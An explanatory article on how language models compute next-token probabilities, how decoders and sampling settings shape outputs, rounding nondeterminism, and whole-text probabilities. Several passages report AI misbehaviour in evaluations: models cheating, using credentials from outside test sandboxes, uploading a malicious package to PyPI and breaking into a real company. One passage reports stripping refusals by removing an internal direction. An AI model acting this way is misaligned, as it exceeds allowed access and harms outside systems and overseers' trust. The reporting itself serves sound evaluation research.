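# A single forward pass and the sampled behavior of a language model

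## The forward pass, the decoder and the loop

A language model is a neural network that takes a text and returns a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. These probabilities are its only output. The answers, essays and computer programs that people credit to a model come from running it in a loop, in which software picks one of the possible next pieces, adds it to the text and runs the network again, often thousands of times for a single reply.

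The decoder usually picks each token partly by chance. A person can therefore send the same request to the same model twice and get a refusal the first time and a full answer the second, even though the same function, with the same stored numbers, computed the probabilities for both replies. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often this kind of change happens in four openly available models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model received 876 harmful requests 20 times each, once for every combination of four randomness levels and five random seeds (the numbers that initialize the random choices). One request for a copyrighted passage drew ten refusals, seven partial answers and three full ones. At the highest randomness level Larsen used, the responses to between 13 and 24% of requests, depending on the model, changed category at least once in five attempts.

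Part of that is measurement noise. Another language model sorted the replies into refusals, partial answers and full answers, and 5 to 12% of requests changed category even with random sampling turned off. But Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found a much larger effect when they made 10,000 attempts per request at unchanged settings. Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model that Larsen also tested, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when the software always took the most probable next piece of text. With random draws instead, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer in 10,000 attempts.

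Whether Llama-3.1-8B refuses these requests depends on what "the model's behavior" means. It could mean the probabilities, the distribution of replies they produce, the one reply on the screen, or whatever a finished product lets through. Telling these apart requires knowing what each part of the system does.

### What the network computes

A model reads and writes text in tokens. Each token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. The context is the full sequence of tokens the network receives before it predicts the next one. In a chat product, this sequence includes the developer's hidden instructions, the user's messages, any documents the software has looked up, and the part of the reply the model has already produced.

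A forward pass is one evaluation of the network on one context. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI agents act differently from run to run, go through the steps. The network turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through many layers. In these layers an operation called attention lets each position take in information from earlier positions, so that by the end the vector at the final position, h, can reflect the whole context. The network then compares h with a vector wᵢ that it learned in training for each token i in the vocabulary:

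zᵢ = wᵢ · h + bᵢ

Here bᵢ is a learned constant, and zᵢ is the token's score, or logit. After training, wᵢ and bᵢ stay the same while h changes with the context, so "Paris" can score high after one sentence and low after another.

A forward pass is a fixed series of arithmetic operations, so the same tokens, weights (the numbers set by training) and numerical conditions always produce the same logits, though real servers can introduce small differences. Some training methods add randomness inside the network, for instance by setting randomly chosen values to zero, but standard software turns this off once the model is in use.

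### From scores to a choice

Logits can be negative and need not add up to anything in particular. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary and makes the probabilities add up to one. T is the temperature, a positive number that the operator chooses. At T = 1 the formula gives the model's own next-token distribution, and any other value changes that distribution before the software picks a token.

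In a toy example, the vocabulary has three tokens with logits of 2, 1 and 0, and each token could begin a reply to a doubtful request.

| Token | Logit | Probability at T = 0.5 | at T = 1 | at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sorry" | 2 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| "Sure" | 1 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| "Well" | 0 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.19 |

(Some columns don't add up to exactly one because of rounding.) The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. At temperature 1, a token whose logit is one point higher than another's is e ≈ 2.7 times as probable; at temperature 0.5, it is about 7.4 times as probable. Lowering the temperature therefore favors the token with the highest logit, and raising it makes the probabilities more even. No token's probability reaches zero, because exp(x) is positive for every x.

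The decoder is the procedure that picks a token from these probabilities. It is outside the network, and its parameters are the decoding settings. A greedy decoder, the simplest kind, always picks the most probable token, here "Sorry", at any temperature. Software that accepts a temperature of zero generally uses greedy decoding for that setting, because the temperature formula would require dividing by zero.

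A sampling decoder draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. In practice, it generates a pseudo-random number between 0 and 1 and picks the token whose range contains it. At temperature 1, a number below about 0.67 gives "Sorry", one from there to about 0.91 gives "Sure", and anything higher gives "Well". In two independent replies to this toy request, one opens with "Sorry" and the other with "Sure" about a third of the time. At temperature 0.5 that happens about a fifth of the time, although the network's computation is the same for every draw and at both temperatures.

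Two further settings remove unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to sum to 1. With k = 2, "Well" drops out, and "Sorry" and "Sure" rise to 0.73 and 0.27. Top-p sampling, or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.8, the set holds "Sorry" and "Sure" at temperature 1, but only "Sorry" at temperature 0.5, because its probability alone then exceeds 0.8.

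Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, proposed top-p because no single k suits every context. Sometimes hundreds of words could reasonably come next, and sometimes only one or two. They wanted to remove the "unreliable tail", tens of thousands of tokens that are each improbable but together come up often enough to derail a text. Unlike changing the temperature, cutting the tail makes the discarded tokens impossible at that step, so whether a model can produce a given sentence may depend on a decoder setting.

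For this reason, Hydari and Iqbal object to calling language models inherently random. The same model can run with a greedy or a sampling decoder. Even a sampled reply is reproducible if the operator fixes the weights, context, settings, numerical conditions and state of the pseudo-random generator.

### The loop

Once the decoder has picked a token, the software appends it to the context and runs the network again. This loop repeats until the decoder picks a special token that marks the end of the text or the reply reaches a length limit. The complete sequence is a run, which researchers also call a trajectory or a rollout. The software must generate tokens one at a time, because the network needs the token just chosen before it can score the next one.

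If the first token drawn is "Sure", the next forward pass starts from the request followed by "Sure". If it is "Sorry", the pass starts from a different text and generally gives different probabilities. A single draw can therefore make two runs diverge permanently. There are also far more possible runs than the three-token example suggests. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ different continuations of just 20 tokens. A single pass directly scores only the 50,000 candidates for the first of those 20 tokens.

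Much of a model's training does not use this loop. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) argue in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* that debates about language models go wrong when people confuse the loop with teacher forcing, the training method in which the model predicts each next token of a text it did not write. Each prediction starts from the true preceding tokens, whatever the model would have predicted, and training adjusts the weights to raise the total log-probability of the text. Suppose the text reads "The capital of Australia is Canberra, a planned city", and the model puts most of its probability on "Sydney" after "is". Training penalizes that prediction, but the model still receives "Canberra" as input for the next one. In the loop, the decoder would probably have picked "Sydney", and every later pass would have had to continue from there.

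A model can predict each token of an existing text well and still be unable to produce such a text itself. Bachmann and Nagarajan demonstrate this with a small puzzle in which several paths lead outward from a central point, and the model must write down the one that ends at a given goal. Under teacher forcing, nearly every step is easy because the preceding text includes the last point reached, and only one connection leads on from it. The exception is the first step from the center, where the model has to know which path reaches the goal. They trained models of two different architectures, and both failed to learn that step. They attribute the failure to the training method rather than the loop, since the network's prediction at that step was already bad. Averaging over all the tokens would hide the failure, but it becomes apparent when the model generates a path itself.

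The same difference matters after training. A researcher who feeds a finished transcript through the network and reads off the probabilities learns how the model scores that transcript. To find out what the model would have written instead, the researcher has to run the loop.

### The software around the loop

A model's reply is only text, so for the model to book a flight or edit a file, a program called the scaffold has to build the context, run the model in a loop, carry out the commands in its output and feed the results back. Hydari and Iqbal describe this cycle for a customer-support agent. The software puts the conversation, the refund policy and a list of available tools into the context, and the model generates a sequence of tokens. The software interprets the tokens as an action, such as looking up an order, performs it and adds the result to the context for the next round. Given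 the same complaint, the agent may ask the customer a question in one run, check the account in another and pass the case to a human in a third.

*Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) notes that some writers use "scaffold" only for what developers assemble before the model runs, and "harness" for the whole layer of software around the model. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) treats the two words as synonyms. Here, "scaffold" means the whole layer. The second paper also points out that developers revise this software much more often than they retrain models, and that an update to it can change what an agent does while the model stays the same.

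### Four objects that share a name

"The model's behavior" can therefore refer to the next-token function, the run distribution, the single run or the deployed system. Alignment claims are statements about whether a model acts against what its developers or users intend. Developers and evaluators seem to make such claims about each of these four.

The next-token function maps every possible context to a next-token distribution. The weights determine this function, so two products with the same weights share it. In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of security organizations and infrastructure providers. In its launch announcement, Anthropic reported that an automated assessment had found a low level of misaligned behavior in Mythos 5. Anthropic inferred that Fable 5 would be similar because the two are the same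 underlying model. The accompanying system card (Anthropic, 2026) also describes them as two configurations of one model. By this argument, whatever carries over from one product to the other must be determined by the weights.

Other claims are about how often a model does something. The run distribution assigns a probability to every possible run from one starting context under fixed decoding settings. Nobody can write it out, so evaluators generate some runs and count how many show the behavior. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives the percentage of runs in cybersecurity tests in which each model tried to cheat, meaning it went outside the task's scope or broke its rules. Every model in the analysis did this in some runs. The percentages are lower bounds, because the AI monitor that read the runs may have missed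 cases.

More recent figures also pool many starting contexts, and so many run distributions. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened test environment in 3.1% of scenarios, against 39% for Mythos 5. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that the security startup Gray Swan found a cheating rate of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 across 25 scenarios.

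A claim can also be about a single recorded run. In one cybersecurity exercise, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software comes, and 15 real systems installed it. The instructions had described the exercise as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In its September 2026 assessment, Anthropic judged that the model had behaved recklessly, given the evidence it had that the internet was real. The same assessment covers an internal research model that broke into a real company's systems and stopped once it recognized them as real. That is true of the recorded run, but when Anthropic's researchers restarted the model from points in the transcript, it continued the attack in most of the new runs, and they concluded that the stop may have been luck.

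The deployed system is the model together with its decoder, its scaffold and any filters the operator has added. Anthropic's launch announcement describes Fable 5 as a model "made safe for general use", and the safeguards it lists are mostly separate AI systems that detect dangerous requests. When one of them flags a request on a topic such as cyberattacks, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Mythos 5 has the same weights but lacks some of these safeguards, and Anthropic restricts who may use it.

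Sometimes the object of a claim changes while the evidence under discussion stays the same. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) covered the PyPI upload and two other break-ins, and called them closer to "a harness and operational failure" than a failure of model alignment. That put most of the fault in the software and its configuration. By September, after studying the same transcripts more closely and rerunning parts of them, the company attributed the models' conduct to biased reasoning and recklessness, which it classed as forms of misalignment.

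## How exactly the next-token distribution is specified

Of these four objects, the next-token function looks the easiest to pin down. In exact arithmetic, the weights would leave nothing about it open.

Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the probabilities a server returns depend slightly on the order in which its hardware adds numbers. Anyone with the weights can compute the next-token distribution for any single context, but there are far too many possible contexts to check them all. A developer who has a model's complete specification can therefore still learn from a user that some odd prompt makes harmful text likely.

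### Why the order of a sum matters

Computers store these numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Going from left to right, it gets 100.4, rounds that to 100, adds the other 0.4 and rounds to 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. Floating-point addition is therefore not associative, which means that, unlike in ordinary addition, the grouping of the numbers can change the sum. Language models usually run in BF16, a 16-bit format that rounds coarsely because it stores only 7 binary digits of each number's fraction, compared with 23 in the 32-bit format FP32.

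The programs that carry out a forward pass on a graphics processor (GPU), called kernels, normally combine their partial sums in a set order. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gives the same bits every time. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025), Horace He therefore rejects the popular explanation that outputs vary because a GPU's many parallel cores finish in an unpredictable order, which changes the sums.

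The order of addition changes with the server's workload. To use the GPU efficiently, a server groups requests that arrive at about the same time into a batch and runs them through the network together. In a large batch, each core can compute whole sums by itself. In a small batch, some cores would sit idle, so the kernel may split each sum among several cores and then add their partial results. The two methods group the same numbers differently and therefore round differently. A user's logits thus depend on how many other people are using the server, although none of their text enters the reply. Resubmitting the entire batch would reproduce the result, but an ordinary user has no control over the batch.

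A kernel is batch-invariant if it adds up each request's numbers in the same order whatever else is in the batch. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote normalization, matrix multiplication and attention, the three operations in a forward pass that involve such sums, to be batch-invariant.

To test the effect, the lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model from Alibaba, and generated 1,000 tokens each time. Decoding was greedy, so every completion should have been the same. Instead, there were 80 different completions, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's birthplace. At token 103, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Those 8 account for at most 8 of the 80 versions, so the other 992 must have diverged later. With the batch-invariant kernels,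 all 1,000 completions were identical.

### How large the noise is

The probabilities can change without altering the greedy choice, so comparing only the output words misses some of the variation. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured the probabilities directly in *Beyond Reproducibility*. They ran each exam question 50 times alongside other randomly chosen questions, on four models and four types of GPU, and compared the runs up to the first token where any two differed. Among the ten most probable tokens at each step, about 90% of the probabilities varied by less than 0.01% and about 1% varied by as much as 5%. The variation was concentrated in probabilities between roughly 0.1 and 0.9.

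The softmax explains this pattern, because the logits themselves varied by similar amounts everywhere. With only two candidate tokens, the probability of the first is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z₁ − z₂)))

and a small change d in the gap between the logits changes p by about p(1 − p)d. A change of 0.1 moves a probability of 0.5 to about 0.525, but moves 0.99 only to 0.991. Rounding therefore matters where the model is undecided. Unlike a change of temperature, it can also alter which token ranks first.

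*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows the two most likely next tokens switching order between two runs of the same question. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, so it chooses a different word in each run, and the two runs then continue from different contexts.

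How rare are these reversals? Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, compared a small Qwen model's top choice at 32,640 positions when it processed each text alone and in a batch of 32. The top token changed at 62 positions (0.19%). Every one of these was a near-tie, with the two leading logits less than 0.05 apart. Repeating the run without the batch changed nothing. On another GPU they varied the number format:

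| Format | Stored binary digits of the fraction | Typical change in the gap between the top two logits | Changed top tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 7 | 0.084 | 320 |
| FP16 | 10 | 0.011 | 45 |
| FP32 | 23 | 0.000012 | 0 |

Reversal rates below 1% per token still add up over a whole answer. After Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty trained a model of this size on math problems in the ordinary way, 53.8% of its greedy answers differed somewhere between the two conditions. Extra training to widen the gaps reduced that to 38.1%, but also lowered accuracy by almost three percentage points.

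Studies disagree about how batch size affects the variation. Fu and colleagues found more variation in larger batches, Yuan and colleagues found more in smaller ones, and Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found almost no effect. The last two argue that a kernel library chooses among a few ways of doing the arithmetic, depending on the shape of the matrices, and that each way always gives the same result, so the variation is not really random. This would explain both the conflicting findings and an odd pattern in their own data. In BF16, more than half of the gaps changed for 384-token texts in batches of 8 or 16, but none changed in batches of 32. None changed for 512-token texts at any batch size they tried, so a test using only texts of that length would have missed the problem.

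Averages over many questions are much steadier than individual texts. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-30B-A3B on 1,319 grade-school math problems under three levels of server load, again with greedy decoding. The wording changed on 790 problems and the final answer on 33, but accuracy stayed between 93.7 and 94.0%. Yuan and colleagues found much more variation in one reasoning model's accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU number and batch size. The test was a 2024 mathematics competition with only 30 problems, so each answer was worth 3.3 points, and the model could write up to 32,768 tokens per problem. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was about one point, although more than 90% of the texts diverged, compared with 2.2% in FP32.

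### When the sampler and the trainer disagree

Small errors can do more harm when developers train on the output. In reinforcement learning, a model generates runs, a program scores them, and an update makes the tokens in high-scoring runs more probable and those in low-scoring runs less probable. Usually, a fast sampler generates the runs, and a separate trainer recalculates the token probabilities and adjusts the weights. The simplest form of the update assumes that both use the same distribution, but their kernels differ, so they compute different probabilities from the same weights.

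*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* gives an extreme example from Qwen3-8B. After "The problem states", the sampler, decoding greedily, chose "that", while the trainer gave a probability of 56% to a colon followed by a blank line. *How Much Training-Inference Mismatch Can On-Policy Distillation Tolerate?* (2026) reports an average mismatch, measured as KL divergence, of 0.0008 nats per token for a standard BF16 sampler. KL divergence is zero only when two distributions are identical, and 0.0008 nats is roughly the divergence between a 50–50 choice and a 52–48 choice.

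Thinking Machines Lab trained a Qwen model on math problems in three ways. The first run didn't correct for the mismatch between sampler and trainer. Its reward collapsed partway through, and the divergence between the two rose sharply at about the same time, around step 318. The second run used importance weighting, which multiplies each token's contribution by the trainer's probability for it divided by the sampler's, so tokens that the sampler produces too often count for less. Training went smoothly, with the divergence mostly around 0.001. The third run used kernels that made sampler and trainer agree bit for bit, so the divergence was exactly zero, and training went smoothly without a correction.

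*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) also reports a collapse, in a comparison where only the sampler differed. With a standard sampler, the training reward of Qwen3-30B-A3B rose to 0.574 and then, after step 280, fell to 0.255. With a matched sampler, it reached 0.753. A test on a smaller model suggests why. Over the first ten steps, 17.3% of token probabilities moved opposite to the direction implied by the score, whereas none did with matched software. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that the problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks, because a tiny numerical change can alter which subnetworks are used.

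In many training systems, rounding is only part of the mismatch, because the sampler also uses weights from several updates ago. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two effects by evaluating the sampler's old weights in the trainer. The numerical part stayed about constant during training, while the part due to old weights grew. With a sampler in a coarser 8-bit format, uncorrected training of a small model ended at 26.4% accuracy, compared with 46.5% with an ordinary BF16 sampler. One of the corrections they tested recovered all the lost accuracy. Their BF16 runs improved normally over 40 steps, so ordinary rounding seems to do damage only over longer runs, which fits the collapses after about 300 steps in the other experiments.

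### The same function by different steps

Matched software would make every probability reproducible to the last bit, but it would not explain why Qwen3-235B assigns almost equal probabilities to "Queens" and "New York". A function pairs inputs with outputs, and an algorithm is a series of steps for computing those outputs. Many algorithms can compute the same function. For example, a person can work out 15 × 12 as 150 + 30 or as 30 × 6, and someone who sees only the answer, 180, cannot tell which method they used.

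*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) proves how much hidden activity can vary while the outputs stay fixed, in a simple network whose two layers only multiply by matrices. The first layer turns an input x into hidden activity W₁x, and the second turns that into the output W₂W₁x. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ changes the hidden activity to QW₁x but leaves the output the same for every input, because the two changes cancel. With these and related changes, the hidden activity can take almost any form without affecting performance on the training data. In one example, the points representing a set of items trace the outline of an elephant, which has nothing to do with the task. The hidden activity can vary much less if the network must also tolerate small random changes to its weights.

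Trained networks do differ in this way. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) examined small networks that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, in which 8 + 6 = 2. Earlier work had found networks that place numbers on a circle and add their angles, but the paper found that networks of similar design often used another method, which works from the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argued that both methods are versions of one more abstract procedure, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. Whether two networks use the same algorithm therefore depends partly on how much detail the description includes.

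The evidence for language models is less direct. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared six models of the GPT-2 design on sentences that the model must finish with the right name. All were 98.9 to 99.8% accurate. By the researchers' measure, one model needed three attention heads (the units that compute attention) to carry the answer, and the other five needed two. Equal accuracy on one task is a much weaker condition than an identical next-token function, so this result shows only that a test score does not reveal the mechanism. The paper also compares two tiny artificial networks, one with feedback loops and one without, whose output probabilities are exactly identical when read after two time steps. No number of such readings can tell the networks apart, but recording a single internal unit can distinguish them with odds of 20 to 1 within about 17 trials.

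The mechanism matters when someone alters the network. He et al. removed a single direction from the internal vectors of five chat models, and the share of 572 harmful requests that the models refused fell from between 65% and 91% to at most 1.4%. Counting refusals beforehand would not have shown that refusal depended on one direction.

Even knowing a network's output for every input would not settle how it represents the function internally. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) uses tiny networks that take a pixel's coordinates and return its color, so the finished picture shows the whole function. One network that draws a skull represents the skull's left-right symmetry internally, while conventional training tends to produce networks that handle the two sides separately. The pictures respond differently when researchers disturb the weights. A follow-up, *Unified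 Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), links the first kind of organization to keeping old abilities when training continues.

### What an exact specification has to include

The claim that the weights specify the next-token distribution exactly is true of the ideal function, which no machine evaluates without rounding. For what a server actually returns, Xin and colleagues use a longer formula:

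y = F(x, s; M, D, T; B)

The output y depends on the prompt x, the random seed s, the model's code and weights M, the deployment D (the GPUs and serving software), a set of numerical choices T, and the state of the batch B. If the computation is batch-invariant, B doesn't affect the output, which is then exactly reproducible, but only with the same deployment and numerical choices. Changing the number of GPUs can produce a different rounding of the same ideal function, and there is no obvious reason to call either result the model's true output.

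Batch-invariant kernels alone don't remove the dependence on the batch B, because serving software also chooses kernels according to the batch, and two kernels that are each batch-invariant can round differently. Some 8-bit formats use one scale factor for the entire batch, so neighboring requests directly affect the rounding. Faulty kernels are also common. *God Does Not Play Dice* (Bao, Wang and Chen, 2026), a paper on kernels written by AI agents, confirmed violations of batch invariance in 19 of the 83 released kernels to which the property applied.

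Until recently, the slowdown from removing the noise was a good reason to tolerate it. In January, *LLM-42* (2026) reported that a single request needing reproducible output could cut the speed of its whole batch by 56%. By November, Xin and colleagues had reduced the extra time per token to between 4 and 17% by fixing in advance the few values through which the batch affects which kernel is chosen. The Chinese developer DeepSeek built batch-invariant kernels for training and serving its V4 model, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). In the widely used serving program vLLM, batch invariance is still in beta, according to vLLM's *Batch Invariance*.

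Rounding noise usually has little effect on estimates of how a model tends to behave. When Yuan and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each competition problem in BF16, average accuracy had a standard deviation below one percentage point across six set-ups. Rounding noise is also far too small to explain the gap that Angell and colleagues found between Llama-3.1-8B's greedy and sampled answers to harmful requests. It matters more when somebody treats one greedy run as the model's definitive answer or ranks two models on a few dozen questions.

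Batch-invariant serving also helps an outsider check which model a company is running. If the deployment is the same, the outsider can repeat a request and compare the outputs bit for bit. Under ordinary serving, a mismatch could come from a different model or from a busier server.

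## From next-token probabilities to the probabilities of whole texts

The next-token function and the decoder together determine the probability of every possible text. Two operators who run the same weights at the same decoding settings therefore have the same run distribution for every prompt, apart from rounding differences, even if their users never see the same reply twice. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. The probability of a behavior is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that show it, and there are usually too many of those to add up.

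### The chain rule

Suppose a reply to a prompt c consists of the tokens x₁ to xₙ, the last of which marks the end of the text. Its probability is

P(x₁ … xₙ | c) = P(x₁ | c) · P(x₂ | c, x₁) · … · P(xₙ | c, x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

where P(x₂ | c, x₁) means the probability of x₂ given the prompt and x₁. This is the chain rule of probability. Each factor is one number from one next-token distribution, after the decoder has applied its temperature and cut-offs. The rule is exact and holds for any distribution over sequences. It doesn't assume that the tokens are independent, because every factor depends on everything before it.

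A behavior usually corresponds to many texts. A model can refuse a request in countless wordings, and a coding agent can delete a file with several different commands. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, therefore define the probability of an outcome as a sum over all the texts from which a parser would read that outcome. The same definition works for behaviors:

P(behavior | c) = Σ P(y | c), over all texts y that show the behavior

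The computed rate of a behavior depends partly on who or what classifies the texts. If one judge counts a half-answer as a refusal and another doesn't, they add up the probabilities of different sets of texts and get different refusal rates for the same model.

The weights and decoding settings determine a behavior's probability, which is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that show the behavior. Computing this sum exactly is impractical, mainly because the number of terms grows exponentially with the length of the text, so evaluators can only estimate it from a sample of runs.

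### An example small enough to write out

A hypothetical model can produce only four texts. Its first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. After A, it produces one of three harmless endings with equal probability. After B, it always produces the same ending, which contains an act its developer doesn't want. By the chain rule, each harmless text has probability 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.2, and the text with the undesired act has probability 0.4 × 1 = 0.4.

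Greedy decoding picks A and then one of the harmless endings, so the act never occurs. Sampling at temperature 1 produces it in 40% of runs.

Dividing the logits by a temperature T is the same as raising each next-token probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to one. At temperature 0.5, the probabilities are therefore squared before rescaling. At the first step, 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.36 and 0.16, and dividing by their sum, 0.52, gives 0.69 for A and 0.31 for B. The second step doesn't change, because squaring and rescaling leaves three equal probabilities equal and a probability of one at one. The act now occurs in 31% of runs.

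Someone could also apply the same power to the probabilities of whole texts. Squaring them gives 0.04 for each of the three harmless texts and 0.16 for the undesired one, a total of 0.28. The act's probability is then 0.16 / 0.28, or 57%.

| Text | Temperature 1 | Token temperature 0.5 | Whole texts squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, first harmless ending | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| A, second harmless ending | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
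| A, third harmless ending | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| B, undesired act | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.57 |

Both procedures use the same power and favor what is already probable under the model. Sharpening the tokens makes the undesired act rarer, but sharpening the texts makes it more common, and higher powers widen the gap. As the power increases, sharpening the tokens approaches greedy decoding, which never picks B. Sharpening the texts approaches always producing the single most probable text, which is the undesired one. That text's share passes 50% at a power of about 1.6.

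### Sharpening tokens and sharpening texts

In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) call it a common misconception that a low token temperature sharpens the distribution of whole texts. Their proof compares the weight each method gives to a candidate next token. Suppose three texts begin with token A, each with probability 0.2, and one text begins with token B, with probability 0.4. Token sharpening adds up the probabilities of all texts that begin with a token, then raises the sum to a power. With a power of 2, A gets (0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2)² = 0.36 and B gets 0.4² = 0.16. Text sharpening raises each text's probability to the power before adding, so A gets 0.2² + 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.12 and B still gets 0.16. Text sharpening therefore favors B, because A's probability is spread over three texts.

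Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, express the difference as a correction factor. Under text sharpening with power α, the weight of a next token x is

p(x)^α · ζ(x), where ζ(x) = Σ p(continuation | x)^α

and the sum runs over everything that could follow x. Without ζ, this is ordinary token sharpening. In the example, ζ is 3 × (1/3)² = 1/3 for A and 1 for B. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) describes the effect in general terms: text sharpening favors tokens whose continuations are more concentrated.

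Token sharpening rescales at every step, while text sharpening rescales once at the end. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows that the two methods agree only if the product of the step-by-step rescaling sums is the same for every text. In this example, the product is 0.52 × 1/3 ≈ 0.17 for the texts that begin with A and 0.52 for the one that begins with B.

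Nobody can directly sharpen a real model's distribution over whole texts, because the final rescaling requires a sum over every possible text. Karan and Du approximate the result with a Markov chain Monte Carlo method, which moves toward a target distribution through repeated random changes. Their program generates a block of 192 tokens, picks a random position in the text so far and has the model rewrite everything after it. It then accepts or rejects the new version based on the probabilities the model assigns to the two versions, with a correction for how likely the model is to propose each. After ten attempts, it moves to the next block.

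They used a power of 4 and tested the method on models that had received little or no reinforcement learning for reasoning. On 500 competition mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 49.6% correctly with ordinary sampling, 69.0% at a low token temperature and 74.8% with the new method. A copy trained with reinforcement learning on similar problems reached 78.5%. The method needed almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

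Later work casts doubt on the explanation for these gains. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) found that such samplers don't reach the sharpened distribution with realistic amounts of computation. At high powers, Karan and Du's procedure mostly just accepted whichever text was more probable. Another sampler developed 64 texts in parallel, but by the end they shared only six distinct beginnings. A simple program that periodically kept and copied the most probable partial texts achieved much the same gains. When Talwar and colleagues trained a model to match the sharpened distribution closely, the improvements were noisy and depended on the model and task.

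The method also does worse on harder problems. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), a small Qwen model answered 13.75% of 30 recent competition problems correctly with the method and 13.33% with greedy decoding. On 90 older problems, it answered 10.00% correctly with the method and 11.11% with greedy decoding. Across the test, the model failed to give a final answer nearly twice as often with the method as with standard sampling.

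These doubts concern how well the method works and don't affect the mathematical difference. Sampling at a low temperature doesn't reveal which complete texts are most probable under the model. If the model usually refuses but words its refusals in enough different ways, a harmful reply with one standard wording could still be the most probable single text.

### Why "never" is a delicate word

To say that a sampled model never does something is, taken literally, to say that a sum of probabilities equals zero. Since the softmax gives no token a probability of zero, the chain rule multiplies only positive numbers, and every text within the length limit has some chance of appearing. (Computers do round extremely small probabilities to zero.)

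Taken this way, the statement is false of every harmful act and every random string of characters. A text of 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.001, has a probability of 10⁻⁶⁰⁰, and no realistic number of runs would produce it. Whether an act occurs in practice depends on the size of the sum and the number of runs. An act with a probability of one in a million would occur about 100 times a day in a product that handles 100 million such requests a day.

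Cutting off unlikely tokens can make the act's probability exactly zero. In the four-text example, top-p sampling with p = 0.5 keeps only A, because A alone reaches the threshold, so the act can't occur. With p = 0.9, both tokens are kept and the act occurs in 40% of runs. Near the threshold, a small change in A's probability can greatly change the act's probability. With p = 0.65 and temperature 1, A's probability of 0.6 falls short of the threshold, so B is kept and the act has a probability of 40%. At temperature 0.5, A's probability rises to 0.69, so B is dropped and the act's probability falls to zero.

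A zero probability that comes from a decoder's cut-off holds only for that decoder and that prompt. Anyone who can change the settings can undo it, including anyone with the weights. The cut-off also removes only individual tokens, and different token sequences can usually produce the same behavior. If the decoder removes "Sure" at the start of a reply, the model can still open with an apology and comply two sentences later. Top-k sampling offers even less protection against unlikely continuations, because with k = 40 it leaves 40 options at every step, even when the model is almost certain of one token.

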